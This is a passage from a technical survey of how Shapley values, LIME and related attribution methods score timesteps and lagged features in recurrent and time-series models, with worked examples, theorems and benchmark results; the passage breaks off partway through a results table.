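Suppose a model returns the maximum of a reading and its lagged copy, both equal to 1, and removed entries are replaced with 0. Removing either one alone leaves the output at 1, so a method that removes one entry at a time would score both at zero. The Shapley value of each is ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.5. If the reading and its copy form a single player, that player has a Shapley value of 1.

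The split into equal halves also occurs in models that use the two entries quite differently:

| Model | Output with both | Output with only one | Output with neither | Shapley value of each | Score as one player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Product | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

A score of 0.5 therefore does not show whether removing that entry would change the model's output. LIME also gives each entry 0.5 in all three cases when its surrogate is fitted to the four combinations with equal weights.

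Copies can also distort a comparison between old and new readings. If a network uses all four copies of an older reading equally, a contribution of 1 appears as four scores of 0.25. The newest reading appears only once, so the same contribution gets a single score of 1. A chart of individual entries would make the newest reading look four times as important as the older one.

Changing only one copy of a value also makes the input contradictory. If SHAP sets the rainfall on day 40 to zero, the "yesterday" column on day 41 may still contain 30 mm, which gives the same day two amounts of rain, unlike any real window.

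The fix is to treat all copies of a reading as one player and give them the same replacement value. Grouping by timestep or by individual feature leaves some copies in place. To score day 40 as an event, TimeSHAP replaces everything in that day's column of the input matrix but leaves the copies on days 41 to 43. To score rainfall as a feature, it replaces the rainfall series but leaves the lagged series. ShaTS can group rainfall with its lagged versions over the whole window, which removes every copy but gives no information about timing. For features that combine several readings, such as a three-day total, a user can alter the original series and recompute the features from it.

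### What changing an old reading measures

Even without copies, the quantity measured at one timestep may affect its later values. Suppose 80% of a river's excess height always carries over to the next day, so a river 10 cm above its normal level one day is 8 cm above it the next. For these two inputs, the recurrence hₜ = 0.5 hₜ₋₁ + xₜ gives 0.5 × 10 + 8 = 13.

Replacing the first reading with zero, the normal level, while keeping the second lowers the output by 5. This is the effect that the first reading has through the network's hidden state. But if the river had been at its normal level on the first day, it would have been normal on the second day too, and the output would have fallen by the full 13, to 0. The 13 also includes the effect of the first day's river level on the second day's.

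Marginal Shapley values give 5 to the first reading and 8 to the second, which is faithful to the network. An engineer who wants to know how opening a sluice on the first day would have changed the forecast needs the total of 13, along with evidence that the carry-over is causal. *Feature Importance for Time Series Data* (Villani, Lockhart and Magazzeni, 2022) proves that the rule for linear models (weight times distance from the replacement) also applies to autoregressive models, which predict a series from a weighted sum of its own past values. Under this rule, a value from two steps ago with a weight of zero scores zero, even if it largely determined the value one step ago.

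### Asymmetric Shapley values

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, developed a version of SHAP that takes account of influences between the inputs. Ordinary Shapley values give every joining order equal weight, while the asymmetric version lets the user choose the weights:

φᵢ = Σ over orders π of w(π) × [v(i and all players before it) − v(all players before i)]

Because the weights w(π) add up to 1, the scores still sum to the prediction minus the reference output. A player that never changes v still scores zero. The only property lost is symmetry, which requires two players with interchangeable effects to get the same score.

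For a time series, Frye, Rowat and Feige put all the weight on chronological order, which reduces the formula to

φₜ = v(1, …, t) − v(1, …, t − 1)

Each timestep gets credit for how much v changes when it is added to the steps before it. In the example with the maximum, the original reading gets 1 and its later copy gets 0. Reversing the order would give the copy all the credit. A window of 50 timesteps requires 51 values of v instead of 2^50, although computing each value may take many network runs.

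Frye, Rowat and Feige use conditional values for v. In the river example, the first reading determines the second, so the scores become 13 and 0. These scores match what would have happened in the world, but they give no credit to a reading that the network multiplies by 1. The mismatch is worse for the network described earlier, which uses only the later of two timesteps with a correlation of 0.9. Its ordinary conditional Shapley values were 0.45 for the earlier timestep and 0.55 for the later one. The chronological values are 0.9 and 0.1, so the timestep the network doesn't use gets nine-tenths of the credit.

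This follows from the method's purpose. Frye, Rowat and Feige write that they aim to account for causes in the data, whereas Janzing and colleagues aim to explain only the model's own calculation.

Chronological Shapley values, which add timesteps in time order, were tested on an LSTM that detects epileptic seizures in one-second brain recordings of 178 timesteps. Averaged over many recordings, the chronological scores fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps, while ordinary Shapley values varied by less than a factor of ten over the whole second. Most seizures last at least 30 seconds, so each recording is an arbitrary snapshot and no part of it should be systematically more informative than another. The high scores at the start therefore reflect the order in which the steps were added, and reversing that order would presumably have moved them to the end. The order was not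 the only difference between the two methods, because the ordinary values used marginal replacements and the chronological ones used conditional replacements.

As a check, Frye, Rowat and Feige trained separate LSTMs on the first part of each recording, using a different cut-off for each network. The accuracy of these networks closely followed the running total of the chronological scores, so the scores can help someone decide how much of a recording to collect. They do not show that the original LSTM made little use of the last 153 steps, since it could have relied on them for information that was also in the first 25.

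The user has to supply the order. Time determines it for successive readings of one sensor, but not for two sensors read at the same moment. According to the documentation of *shapr* (2025), a software package for conditional Shapley values, a partial order is enough. The documentation also covers causal Shapley values, a related method by Heskes and colleagues. For this method, the user must also specify which groups of features are confounded, meaning that something else influences several features in the group at once. Frye, Rowat and Feige warn that incorrect causal assumptions would cancel the benefits of their method.

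### Time-consistent Shapley values

Villani and colleagues object that SHAP treats one feature at different timesteps as unrelated players. They borrow a solution from the theory of games that unfold over time, in which partners who have agreed to cooperate receive payments in stages so that none of them gains by leaving early. The calculation has three steps:

1. Compute a Shapley value for each feature over the whole window, as in TimeSHAP's feature scores. Call it φ(0, i) for feature i.
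2. Keep the first t timesteps at their real values for all features, and compute each feature's Shapley value over the rest of the window. Call it φ(t, i), and repeat for every t.
3. Give each further timestep the score β(t, i) = φ(t, i) − φ(t + 1, i), which is the amount by which the feature's remaining credit falls when that timestep joins the fixed history.

For the recurrence with inputs 4, 2 and 1, the remaining credit falls from 3 to 2, then 1, then 0, so each input scores 1. The method needs about W × 2^N coalitions for W timesteps and N features, compared with 2^(W × N) when each entry is treated separately. With ten timesteps and five features, that is 320 coalitions instead of about 10^15.

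With only one feature, β is the change in output as each real value replaces a zero in chronological order. The time-consistent scores then equal asymmetric Shapley values that use zeros as replacements. With several features, the method still adds the timesteps chronologically but treats the features symmetrically.

Using zeros avoids giving credit to inputs that the network ignores, but the fixed order can still mislead. In the earlier gate example, step 2 adds 1 to the output, and steps 1 and 3 add 6 only when both are present.

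| Example, with zeros as replacements | Ordinary Shapley values | Chronological scores |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrence with inputs 4, 2 and 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Maximum of a reading and its later copy | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 |
| Step 1 opens a gate for step 3 | 3, 1, 3 | 0, 1, 6 |

Chronological scores credit the earlier of two timesteps when either would be enough to change the output, and the later one when both are necessary, because the output doesn't change until the later one arrives. This is a serious limitation for a gated network, since an early reading that determines whether a later one affects the output can score zero.

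Villani and colleagues compared their time-consistent method with a version of KernelSHAP on a small LSTM network that read ten-timestep windows of household electricity data. Both methods used zeros as replacement values and 1,000 altered windows. KernelSHAP's scores followed a similar curve at every timestep, while the time-consistent scores jumped in different places and could be large far back in the window. They did not test which set of scores was more faithful.

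Part of the difference may come from what they compared. They interpret the score at the oldest timestep as the feature's importance for the prediction overall. This fits φ, which covers the whole remaining window, but not β, which covers a single step. If the β scores were calculated exactly, they would add up to the same total as KernelSHAP's, but Villani and colleagues expected the totals to differ.

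### Effects that appear later

Some recurrent networks produce a new prediction at every timestep, such as a patient's risk of dying, updated each hour. Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, developed a method called FIT for such models, which scores a new reading by how much of the latest change in the prediction it explains:

score = KL(new prediction ‖ previous prediction) − KL(new prediction ‖ prediction with only this reading added)

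Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. To add only one reading, FIT keeps that reading and uses a recurrent generative model to fill in the other features at that timestep. Suppose the predicted risk rises from 10% to 80%, and heart rate alone would have raised it to 60%. The first term, which compares 80% with 10%, is 1.36, and the second, which compares 80% with 60%, is 0.09, so heart rate scores the difference, 1.27. It would score zero if it explained none of the change, and below zero if it moved the prediction further from 80%. FIT can also score several features together, which is useful when a simultaneous change in heart rate and blood pressure matters more than a change in either alone.

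The method assumes that a reading affects the prediction as soon as it arrives. Tonekaboni and colleagues acknowledge that capturing delayed effects would require comparing predictions further apart in time and generating several timesteps at once.

Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, took up this problem with WinIT. Removing one reading may have little effect because the readings after it carry much of the same information. WinIT therefore removes a whole stretch of the feature, from timestep a to the time of the prediction b, and measures the change in the prediction. It then does the same for the stretch that starts one step later:

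score of a for the prediction at b = change after removing a to b − change after removing a + 1 to b

Suppose a spike at step 10 changes the prediction at step 12. Removing the readings from step 9 or step 10 onward removes the spike, while removing them from step 11 onward keeps it. Only the score for step 10 compares a case without the spike to a case with it, so only that score is large. WinIT then averages each reading's scores over the predictions in a window that starts at that reading. A generative model fills in the removed readings from earlier observations.

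Leung and colleagues tested the methods on a GRU that read three artificial series. The correct label changed from 0 to 1 when the first spike appeared in one particular series or, in a second version of the data, two steps later. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 when a method ranks the true spikes above everything else and close to 0 when it ranks them no better than chance.

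| Method | Area, no delay | Area, two-step delay | Average rank of the true spike, two-step delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinIT | 1.000 | 0.996 | 1.0 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.887 | 0.883 | 1.3 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.426 | 0.465 | 2.7 |
| FIT | 0.803 | 0.002 | 168 |

FIT failed on the delayed version because the label changes only after the spike, when FIT is scoring other readings. The delay did not hurt GradientSHAP, which explains the prediction from the whole history and usually ranked the true spike near the top. WinIT's performance improved until its window covered three steps, just enough to include the spike and the label change two steps later, and then levelled off. A user therefore needs a window long enough to contain the delay, even when the delay is unknown.

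WinIT also adds a feature's readings in chronological order, scoring each by how much closer it brings the prediction to the real one when added to the earlier readings. The spike data suit this approach because the label depends only on the first spike, but they include no case where an early reading matters only in combination with a later one. WinIT could also fail on lagged columns if it removed rainfall but left yesterday's rainfall in another column. It can remove several features together, so users could include the lagged copies.

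### Explaining the prediction at every step

When a network produces an output at each timestep, the same reading has a different lag, and usually a different score, for each output. The small recurrence returns 4, 4 and 3 after its three inputs. With zeros as replacements, the contributions are:

| | Output at step 1 | Output at step 2 | Output at step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input at step 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
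| Input at step 2 | none | 2 | 1 |
| Input at step 3 | none | none | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Each column explains one output, and each row shows how the effect of one input fades. Villani and colleagues use the term "event detection" for adding up a reading's scores over all the overlapping windows that contain it, which amounts to adding along a row. The row totals here are 7, 3 and 1, and the first input leads partly because it had three outputs to affect. In a long series, most readings occur in the same number of windows, so this advantage disappears. However, a reading that raises one prediction and lowers the next can still have a total near zero.

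*Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (Escudero-Arnanz, Soguero-Ruiz and colleagues, 2024) adapts TimeSHAP to explain outputs at every time step. For each of a patient's first 14 days in intensive care, the paper's GRU estimates whether the patient has a multidrug-resistant infection. The adapted method, IT-SHAP, explains the output on day t using only days 1 to t. Patients stay for different lengths of time, so a binary mask marks which values exist.

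For a 14-day stay, scoring each observation day against every prediction day on or after it would give 105 scores for each feature. IT-SHAP summarises each patient with one score per feature per day. These scores do not separate the day of an observation from the day of the prediction it affected, so a reader cannot tell whether a bacterial culture on day 2 mattered immediately or a week later.

Across the patients, IT-SHAP gave high scores to earlier cultures of *Staphylococcus* and *Pseudomonas* that were not yet drug-resistant. A specialist clinician supported the interpretation, and Escudero-Arnanz and colleagues describe the results as consistent with clinical understanding. This is evidence of plausibility, but the researchers did not test whether the scores were faithful to the GRU.

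### Lag scores that people find helpful

Saluja, Malhi and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Explainability for Multivariate Time Series*, tested explanations of lagged features on people. They used monthly records of five kinds of sales activity, such as meetings with top clients, from Futurice, a consultancy in Helsinki, to predict the number of deals closed each month. Their model was a support vector regression, which has no hidden state, and it received the current and previous months' activities as separate columns. The best version used three previous months, giving 20 columns, and had an average error of 9.29%.

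LIME and KernelSHAP explained ten of the model's predictions. Of 60 participants, 20 saw LIME's explanations, 20 saw KernelSHAP's, and 20 saw only the inputs and the prediction. Those who saw an explanation reported whether it had helped them understand the prediction, and the others reported whether they understood the prediction.

| Group | "Yes" answers out of 200 |
|---|---|
| LIME | 86 |
| SHAP | 82 |
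| No explanation | 7 |

The difference between LIME and SHAP was not statistically significant. Saluja and colleagues conclude that both methods greatly helped people understand the model, although participants said in more than half of the cases that the explanation had not helped.

The study's main criterion for judging an explanation is whether it improves human understanding, and it criticises an earlier evaluation by Schlegel and colleagues for not involving people. Jacovi and Goldberg, by contrast, would keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness. The study's participants never had to predict how the forecast would change if a past month's activity had been different, so they might have found a chart with the months shuffled just as helpful.

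For example, LIME and SHAP explained the forecast for December 2018 differently. LIME gave the most weight to the time sales staff spent in meetings in December, which it scored as strongly lowering the forecast. SHAP gave the most weight to meetings about top clients in November, and all five of its highest-scoring features raised the forecast. Only three features appeared in both top-five lists. Some of this disagreement may arise because LIME compares ranges of values while SHAP compares the input with background data. But a manager would draw different conclusions from the two explanations about which month mattered, and the participants' answers cannot show which explanation matched the model more closely.

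## What can a list of scores per timestep not show?

A list of scores gives each timestep a single number, so it cannot show how timesteps act together or whether their order matters. It also does not reliably predict what would happen if one input changed slightly. These limits apply even to exact scores, which are hard to compute for some recurrent networks.

### Two flags that cancel out

Suppose a pump has one button that turns it on if it is off and off if it is on. At each timestep, a recurrent network reads a flag, 1 if someone pressed the button and 0 if not, and outputs whether the pump is running. The recurrence hₜ = |hₜ₋₁ − xₜ|, starting from zero, does this exactly. With two timesteps, the output is 1 when the button was pressed at exactly one of them.

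In the window to be explained, both timesteps carry a flag, so the pump is off. Zeros replace removed flags.

| Flags kept | Network's output | Best linear fit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.5 |
| First only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0 | 0.5 |

The Shapley value of each flag is ½(1 − 0) + ½(0 − 1) = 0. A LIME surrogate that weights the four cases equally also gives both flags a slope of zero. Yet removing either flag would switch the output from 0 to 1. A network that always returned 0 would get the same scores.

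The LIME surrogate's R² is 0 here, which is a warning that it fits the model poorly. SHAP's usual check passes, because the scores correctly add up to the prediction minus the reference output, 0 − 0. Merging the two timesteps into one player doesn't help, because the merged player also scores 0.

Other replacement values change the scores but don't solve the problem. If the replacements come from windows in which each flag is set half the time, independently of the other, both flags score −0.25 for the pump network. They would also each score −0.25 for a network that outputs 1 minus half the number of flags set. But when one flag is removed, the pump network's output rises to 1, while the other network's rises to 0.5.

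### Scoring pairs of timesteps

A Shapley interaction value measures how much the effect of one player depends on the presence of another. For players i and j it is

Iᵢⱼ = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i, j} of [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 2)! / (|F| − 1)! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S) ]

With only two flags, S must be empty and its weight is 1, so the interaction is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. Each flag alone adds 1 to the output, but both together add 0. This is 2 less than the sum of their separate effects.

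Interaction values also separate the three models of a reading and its lagged copy, which had identical Shapley values:

| Model, with both inputs at 1 and zeros as replacements | Shapley values | Interaction value |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.5, 0.5 | −1 |
| Average | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| Product | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |
| Exactly one flag | 0, 0 | −2 |

A positive value means the inputs depend on each other for their effect. A negative value means they can replace each other or, as with the pump, cancel out.

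The drawback is the number of pairs. A window of 50 timesteps has 1,225 of them, so the reader has to interpret 1,225 scores instead of 50. The 900 entries of the ECMWF river model have 404,550 pairs. An exact calculation can reuse the network outputs needed for ordinary Shapley values, but 50 timesteps already require 2^50 of those. A calculation from sampled coalitions has to estimate many more scores than it would for single timesteps, each from differences between four outputs.

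Pairwise interaction values may not be enough, either. If someone presses the pump's button three times, the output is 1 and each flag scores 1/3. The interaction between any two flags is −2 without the third flag and +2 with it, so the average is 0. A network that averaged the three flags would have the same scores and the same average pair interactions. Only a three-way interaction value would distinguish the two networks, and 50 timesteps form 19,600 groups of three.

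*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that one score per feature cannot represent some very simple functions that have only one group of correlated features, while scores for groups of features can.

### Losing the order

LIME and SHAP normally either keep each value at its timestep or replace it, without reordering the values. Their scores therefore cannot show whether the network would respond differently if two events had happened in the opposite order.

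*ReX* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) illustrates the problem using the sentence "Bob is not a bad boy", which a sentiment classifier built on BERT, a transformer, correctly rated as positive. LIME gave high positive scores to both "not" and "bad". A reader might therefore expect the model to rate "Bob is a bad boy" as positive too, but the model rated it as negative.

Their other example uses Anchors to explain an LSTM. Anchors is a method from LIME's developers that looks for a rule sufficient to produce the prediction. The LSTM rated "He never fails in any exam" as positive and "He never attends any lecture, so he fails in any exam" as negative. Anchors returned the same rule for both, that the sentence contains "never" and "fails".

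ReX changes only two parts of these methods. It adds statements about position to the surrogate, such as "this word occurs at position 2 or later" or "these two words occur, with the second right after the first". It also deletes some elements from the altered inputs and swaps others, so that the new statements are true of some samples and false of others. For the BERT sentence, LIME with ReX gave the highest score to "not" before "bad", and negative scores to each word separately. For the LSTM, the rules became "never" immediately before "fails" for the positive sentence, and "never" at least two places before "fails" for the negative one.

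Liu and Zhang measured how often the surrogate predicted the same class as the model on altered inputs. Two of their models, the sentiment LSTM and a network that detects anomalies in electrocardiograms, were recurrent.

| Recurrent network and method | Agreement without ReX | Agreement with ReX |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment LSTM, LIME | 58.5% | 75.1% |
| Sentiment LSTM, KernelSHAP | 63.6% | 86.1% |
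| Anomaly detector, LIME | 62.3% | 80.1% |
| Anomaly detector, KernelSHAP | 62.9% | 77.4% |

For the LSTM, an Anchors rule applied to 10.8% of altered sentences, up from 1.9%, with slightly better precision. LIME took about four seconds to explain a sentence, up from 0.15.

These gains show that the surrogates better predict the networks' behaviour on altered inputs, but nobody knew in advance which words or readings the networks used. A surrogate with many more terms also usually fits better. For KernelSHAP, low agreement was never evidence that the Shapley values were wrong. The weights that ReX adds are not Shapley values of separate players, since "not before bad" cannot be true when "not" is absent.

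In a user study, nineteen computer science students saw explanations of five sentences and then predicted the LSTM's output on ten new sentences for each. When they chose to predict, they were right 48.3% of the time with ordinary Anchors rules and 87.3% with ReX. Having people predict outputs is a stricter test than asking them whether an explanation helped, as Saluja and colleagues did, but this study did not include LIME or SHAP.

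Measurement data are harder to rearrange than sentences. Deleting a day from a weather window shifts all the earlier days, and swapping a January day with a July one produces a sequence of weather that never occurs. Liu and Zhang acknowledge that realistic alterations are hard to find for series such as share prices.

### Why a score does not predict the effect of a change

Many users want to know how a model's prediction would change if one entry were a little higher or lower. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a broad class of models, using Shapley values to answer this question is no better than guessing.

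The paper's main theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. Completeness is the adding-up property of Shapley values. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score that its own function would give it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, and so does GradientSHAP, whose formula matches the paper's general definition of Integrated Gradients. The theorem does not cover LIME.

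It also requires three conditions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its present value.
- Some replacement values lie outside the range the user is asking about.
- The class of models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it.

Moderately sized networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, meet the last condition. LSTMs and GRUs with the usual smooth gates can only approximate functions with sharp corners, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them. But close approximations of its counterexamples should cause much the same problems.

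A score doesn't show whether a small increase in an input would raise or lower the output. Suppose the only player is today's temperature, which is 20 °C, and its replacement is 10 °C. Two networks both output 5 at 20 °C and 2 at 10 °C. The temperature's score depends only on those two outputs, so it is 3 in each network, even if one network's output rises with temperature between 18 and 22 °C and the other's falls.

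Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for any score and any two local behaviours, two networks can share that score while each shows a different one of the behaviours. So if a rule uses the score to infer whether the output rises or falls with a feature, and is right for every network whose output rises, it must be wrong for some network whose output falls. The same applies to rules for deciding whether the output is sensitive to a feature, so a score of zero does not prove that the feature has no effect. The scores are still correct as contributions, but users cannot treat them as sensitivities.

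This is a worst-case result, and the scores might be more reliable for a particular trained network. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ReLU networks on five tabular datasets and convolutional networks on three image datasets. They used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images. None of the networks was recurrent. Their version of LIME also drew its samples around the input, and LIME's tool for recurrent networks does not, so that tool may not do as well.

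Their own solution is to ask the model directly. To find out whether an output is sensitive to one entry, a user can try random values of that entry and see whether the output ever moves by more than a threshold ε. If the output changes by at most L per unit of input and the values span a distance δ, n runs detect a sensitive model with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and never raise a false alarm. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs give 92%. Varying ten entries together takes about 20,000 runs for a similar result, because the number grows exponentially with the number of entries. Direct queries therefore suit narrow questions. For the pump, running the network once without each flag is enough to reveal that the output depends on both.

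### High scores for irrelevant features

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) compares Shapley values with a logical definition of relevance. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would no longer be sufficient if any feature were removed.

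Their example is a decision tree with four yes-or-no features that outputs 1 when the first feature is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. When all four features are 0, the output is 0. Fixing the last three at 0 guarantees this output, so they are relevant and the first feature is not. But if all combinations of values are equally likely, the first feature gets the largest score, 0.17, and each of the others gets −0.12.

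The calculation is correct. The first feature gets a positive score because its value of 0 makes an output of 1 possible, which raises the average output over the altered inputs. But on the input being explained, changing that feature alone has no effect, while changing any of the others switches the output to 1.

Marques-Silva and Huang then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 61.7% of them, an irrelevant feature had a larger score, in absolute size, than a relevant one for at least one input. Across the million or so pairs of a function and an input, this happened in about 10%, and an irrelevant feature had the largest score in only 0.16%. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in functions with any number of yes-or-no features. For the parity5+5 dataset, however, *The Inadequacy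 of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) reports that the only irrelevant feature scored lower than several relevant ones.

Marques-Silva and Huang reject the reply that the positive sign sets the first feature apart from the three negative ones. Their reason is that the feature plays no part in fixing the prediction at 0 or in changing it. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) lists another possible criticism, which is that other definitions of Shapley values exist. Switching between marginal and conditional values would not change the decision tree's scores, because its features are independent.

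A more basic reply is that relevance and contribution are different quantities. A Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over many altered versions of the input, while relevance concerns which features guarantee this prediction. The counterexamples are therefore a strong argument against using the scores to decide which features can be ignored, but they do not show that the scores are wrong as measures of average contribution.

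*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) keeps Shapley's formula and changes v, the value of a coalition. One option is to set v to 1 if the coalition is sufficient for the prediction and to 0 otherwise. The decision tree's scores then become 0, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3, and the pump's two flags get 1/2 each. For a recurrent network, however, sampling cannot establish that a coalition is sufficient, because that requires proving that no possible values of the removed entries would change the prediction.

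### When exact scores are within reach

Research on exact Shapley values has identified sequence models for which the computing time grows only polynomially with the length of the sequence. The main example is the weighted automaton, which reads symbols from a finite alphabet and computes

f(w) = αᵀ A(w₁) A(w₂) … A(w_L) β

Here α and β are fixed vectors, and each symbol has its own matrix A, which updates the state. In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions*, Marzouk and de la Higuera (2024) note that weighted automata are equivalent to a kind of linear recurrent network in which the input multiplies the hidden state. They prove that conditional Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time for these models if each symbol's probability depends only on the symbol before it.

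*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) later extended the analysis to marginal Shapley values and to recurrent classifiers with ReLU units. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) proved that marginal values for linear recurrent networks can also be computed efficiently in parallel.

| Model | Shapley values | Assumption about the inputs | Exact calculation |
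|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted automaton | Marginal | Independent, taken from a dataset, or from a hidden Markov model | Polynomial time |
| Weighted automaton | Conditional | Each symbol depends only on the previous one | Polynomial time |
| Weighted automaton | Conditional | Taken from a dataset, or from a hidden Markov model | At least NP-hard |
| Linear recurrent network | Marginal | A broad class that includes hidden Markov models | Polynomial time, efficient in parallel |
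| ReLU recurrent classifier | Marginal | Independent | NP-hard |
| ReLU recurrent classifier | One fixed replacement sequence | None needed | coNP-hard |

No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard or coNP-hard problem in polynomial time. The proof for marginal values in ReLU networks uses the fact that the scores add up to the prediction minus the average output. Anyone who could compute all the scores quickly could also compute that average and use it to decide whether the network assigns any sequence to class 1, which is an NP-hard problem.

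The results do not cover LSTMs or GRUs. They also describe the worst case as the number of players grows, so an exact calculation with ten players is still practical for any network. A fast exact calculation also does not make the scores more informative. A weighted automaton can represent the pump with two numbers, one for "off" and one for "on", and each flag swaps them. Its exact scores are easy to compute, but for two presses they are still 0 and 0.

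*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds on each Shapley value for neural networks in general. Its algorithm divides the coalitions into groups, bounds the effect of adding a player across each group, and splits the groups until the bounds are close enough. The worst-case running time is still exponential, but on tabular and image data the algorithm handled far more coalitions than earlier exact methods. Similar bounds for a recurrent network would let users distinguish errors in estimating the scores from limitations of the scores themselves.

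## Do LIME and SHAP find the right timesteps when the right answer is known?

LIME and SHAP find the right timesteps only some of the time. A version of LIME designed for text was very good at finding the right passage but often missed a single important word far from the end of the sentence. On artificial time series, SHAP methods located informative timesteps better than they located the informative features within them. Few of these tests applied LIME or KernelSHAP to a recurrent network. Most also treat the inputs that contain useful information as the right answer, but the network may not use those inputs.

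### Finding a passage and finding a word

In 2018, Poerner and colleagues tested explanations of text classifiers in two ways that didn't need human labels. In the first, they shuffled sentences from different documents and joined them ten at a time. A network trained on ordinary documents classified each hybrid, and an explanation counted as a hit if its top word came from a document of the predicted class. The documents were Yelp reviews, which are positive or negative, and newsgroup posts on 20 topics.

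For the second test, they cut Wikipedia sentences off just before the verb and had a network predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. The answer depends on the subject, which can be many words back. When the prediction was right, an explanation scored a hit if its top word was the subject.

One of the methods they compared was layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, which later tests on recurrent networks also use for comparison. It starts with the network's output and passes it backwards. Each unit j divides its relevance Rⱼ among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each one contributed:

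Rᵢ = Σⱼ [aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ] × Rⱼ

Here aᵢ is the activity of unit i and wᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to unit j. If contributions of 6 and −2 give a unit a total of 4, and its relevance is also 4, LRP passes back 6 and −2. Unlike DeepLIFT, LRP needs no reference input. For both methods, Poerner and colleagues gave all the relevance at gates to the signal.

The table shows the percentage of hits for GRUs and LSTMs. LIMSSE is the version of LIME that samples short substrings. Occlusion replaces words with zeros and measures the change in the network's score.

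| Method | Yelp, GRU / LSTM | Newsgroups, GRU / LSTM | Subject of verb, GRU / LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMSSE | 94 / 93 | 85 / 83 | 62 / 67 |
| Occlusion, one word | 80 / 74 | 78 / 60 | 91 / 86 |
| Occlusion, seven words | 92 / 93 | 78 / 74 | 64 / 63 |
| LRP | 92 / 91 | 82 / 79 | 90 / 86 |
| DeepLIFT | 91 / 94 | 82 / 78 | 91 / 85 |
| Random word | 69 / 70 | 20 / 22 | 27 / 27 |
| Last word before the verb | not applicable | not applicable | 66 / 66 |

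Picking a word at random scores about 70% on Yelp, because there are only two classes and most sentences in a hybrid usually belong to the predicted one. LIMSSE's Yelp results are therefore weaker evidence than its newsgroup results, where it scored about four times as high as chance.

On the verb test, LIMSSE did no better than always choosing the last word, because its samples contain at most six words. In one sentence, 13 words separate the subject, "information", from the verb, so no sample reaches from the subject to the verb. The network receives fragments such as "the christian religion to the islands", in which "religion" is a plausible subject, and predicts a verb as if it came next. Poerner and colleagues found that LIMSSE highlighted any singular noun, whatever its role in the full sentence.

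The best number of words to occlude at once depended on the task. Replacing seven words at a time helped on Yelp, where many words express the same opinion and removing one changes little. It hurt on the verb test, where one word decides the answer and occluding a wide stretch spreads that word's credit over its neighbours. Users of LIME and SHAP face the same choice when they group timesteps into segments. On the verb test, deleting a word also worked less well than replacing it with zeros, with hit rates of 81% and 79% instead of 91% and 86%.

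The marked answers are imperfect. A positive review can contain a negative sentence, and in "few if any events in history", the word "few" is a good clue to a plural verb even though the subject is "events". If a network relied on "few", a faithful explanation would look wrong. *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (2020) is somewhat reassuring because it found that LSTMs were better at this task when they distinguished the subject more clearly from other nouns. But it measured that distinction with LRP, so it cannot independently confirm that LRP's scores are right.

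### Adding and subtracting two numbers

Arras and colleagues devised a task in 2019 with less room for doubt. An LSTM reads a sequence of numbers and has to add two of them, or subtract the second from the first. Each timestep has two features. The two numbers that count appear in the first feature, and all the others appear in the second:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
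| First feature | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Second feature | 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 |

The correct output here is 1.5 for addition and 0.3 for subtraction. For each task, Arras and colleagues trained 50 LSTMs with a single memory cell on sequences of 4 to 10 steps and tested them on sequences of 13 or 14. The mean squared error stayed below 0.0001. A network this accurate must use both numbers, and the values of the other numbers can have almost no effect on its output.

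A good explanation should therefore give nearly all the credit to two timesteps. For subtraction, the first score should rise with the first number (a correlation of 1), and the second score should fall as the second number rises (a correlation of −1).

| Method | Credit on the two numbers, addition | Credit on the two numbers, subtraction | Correlation with first number, subtraction | Correlation with second number, subtraction |
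|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 99.7% | 98.3% | 0.98 | −0.99 |
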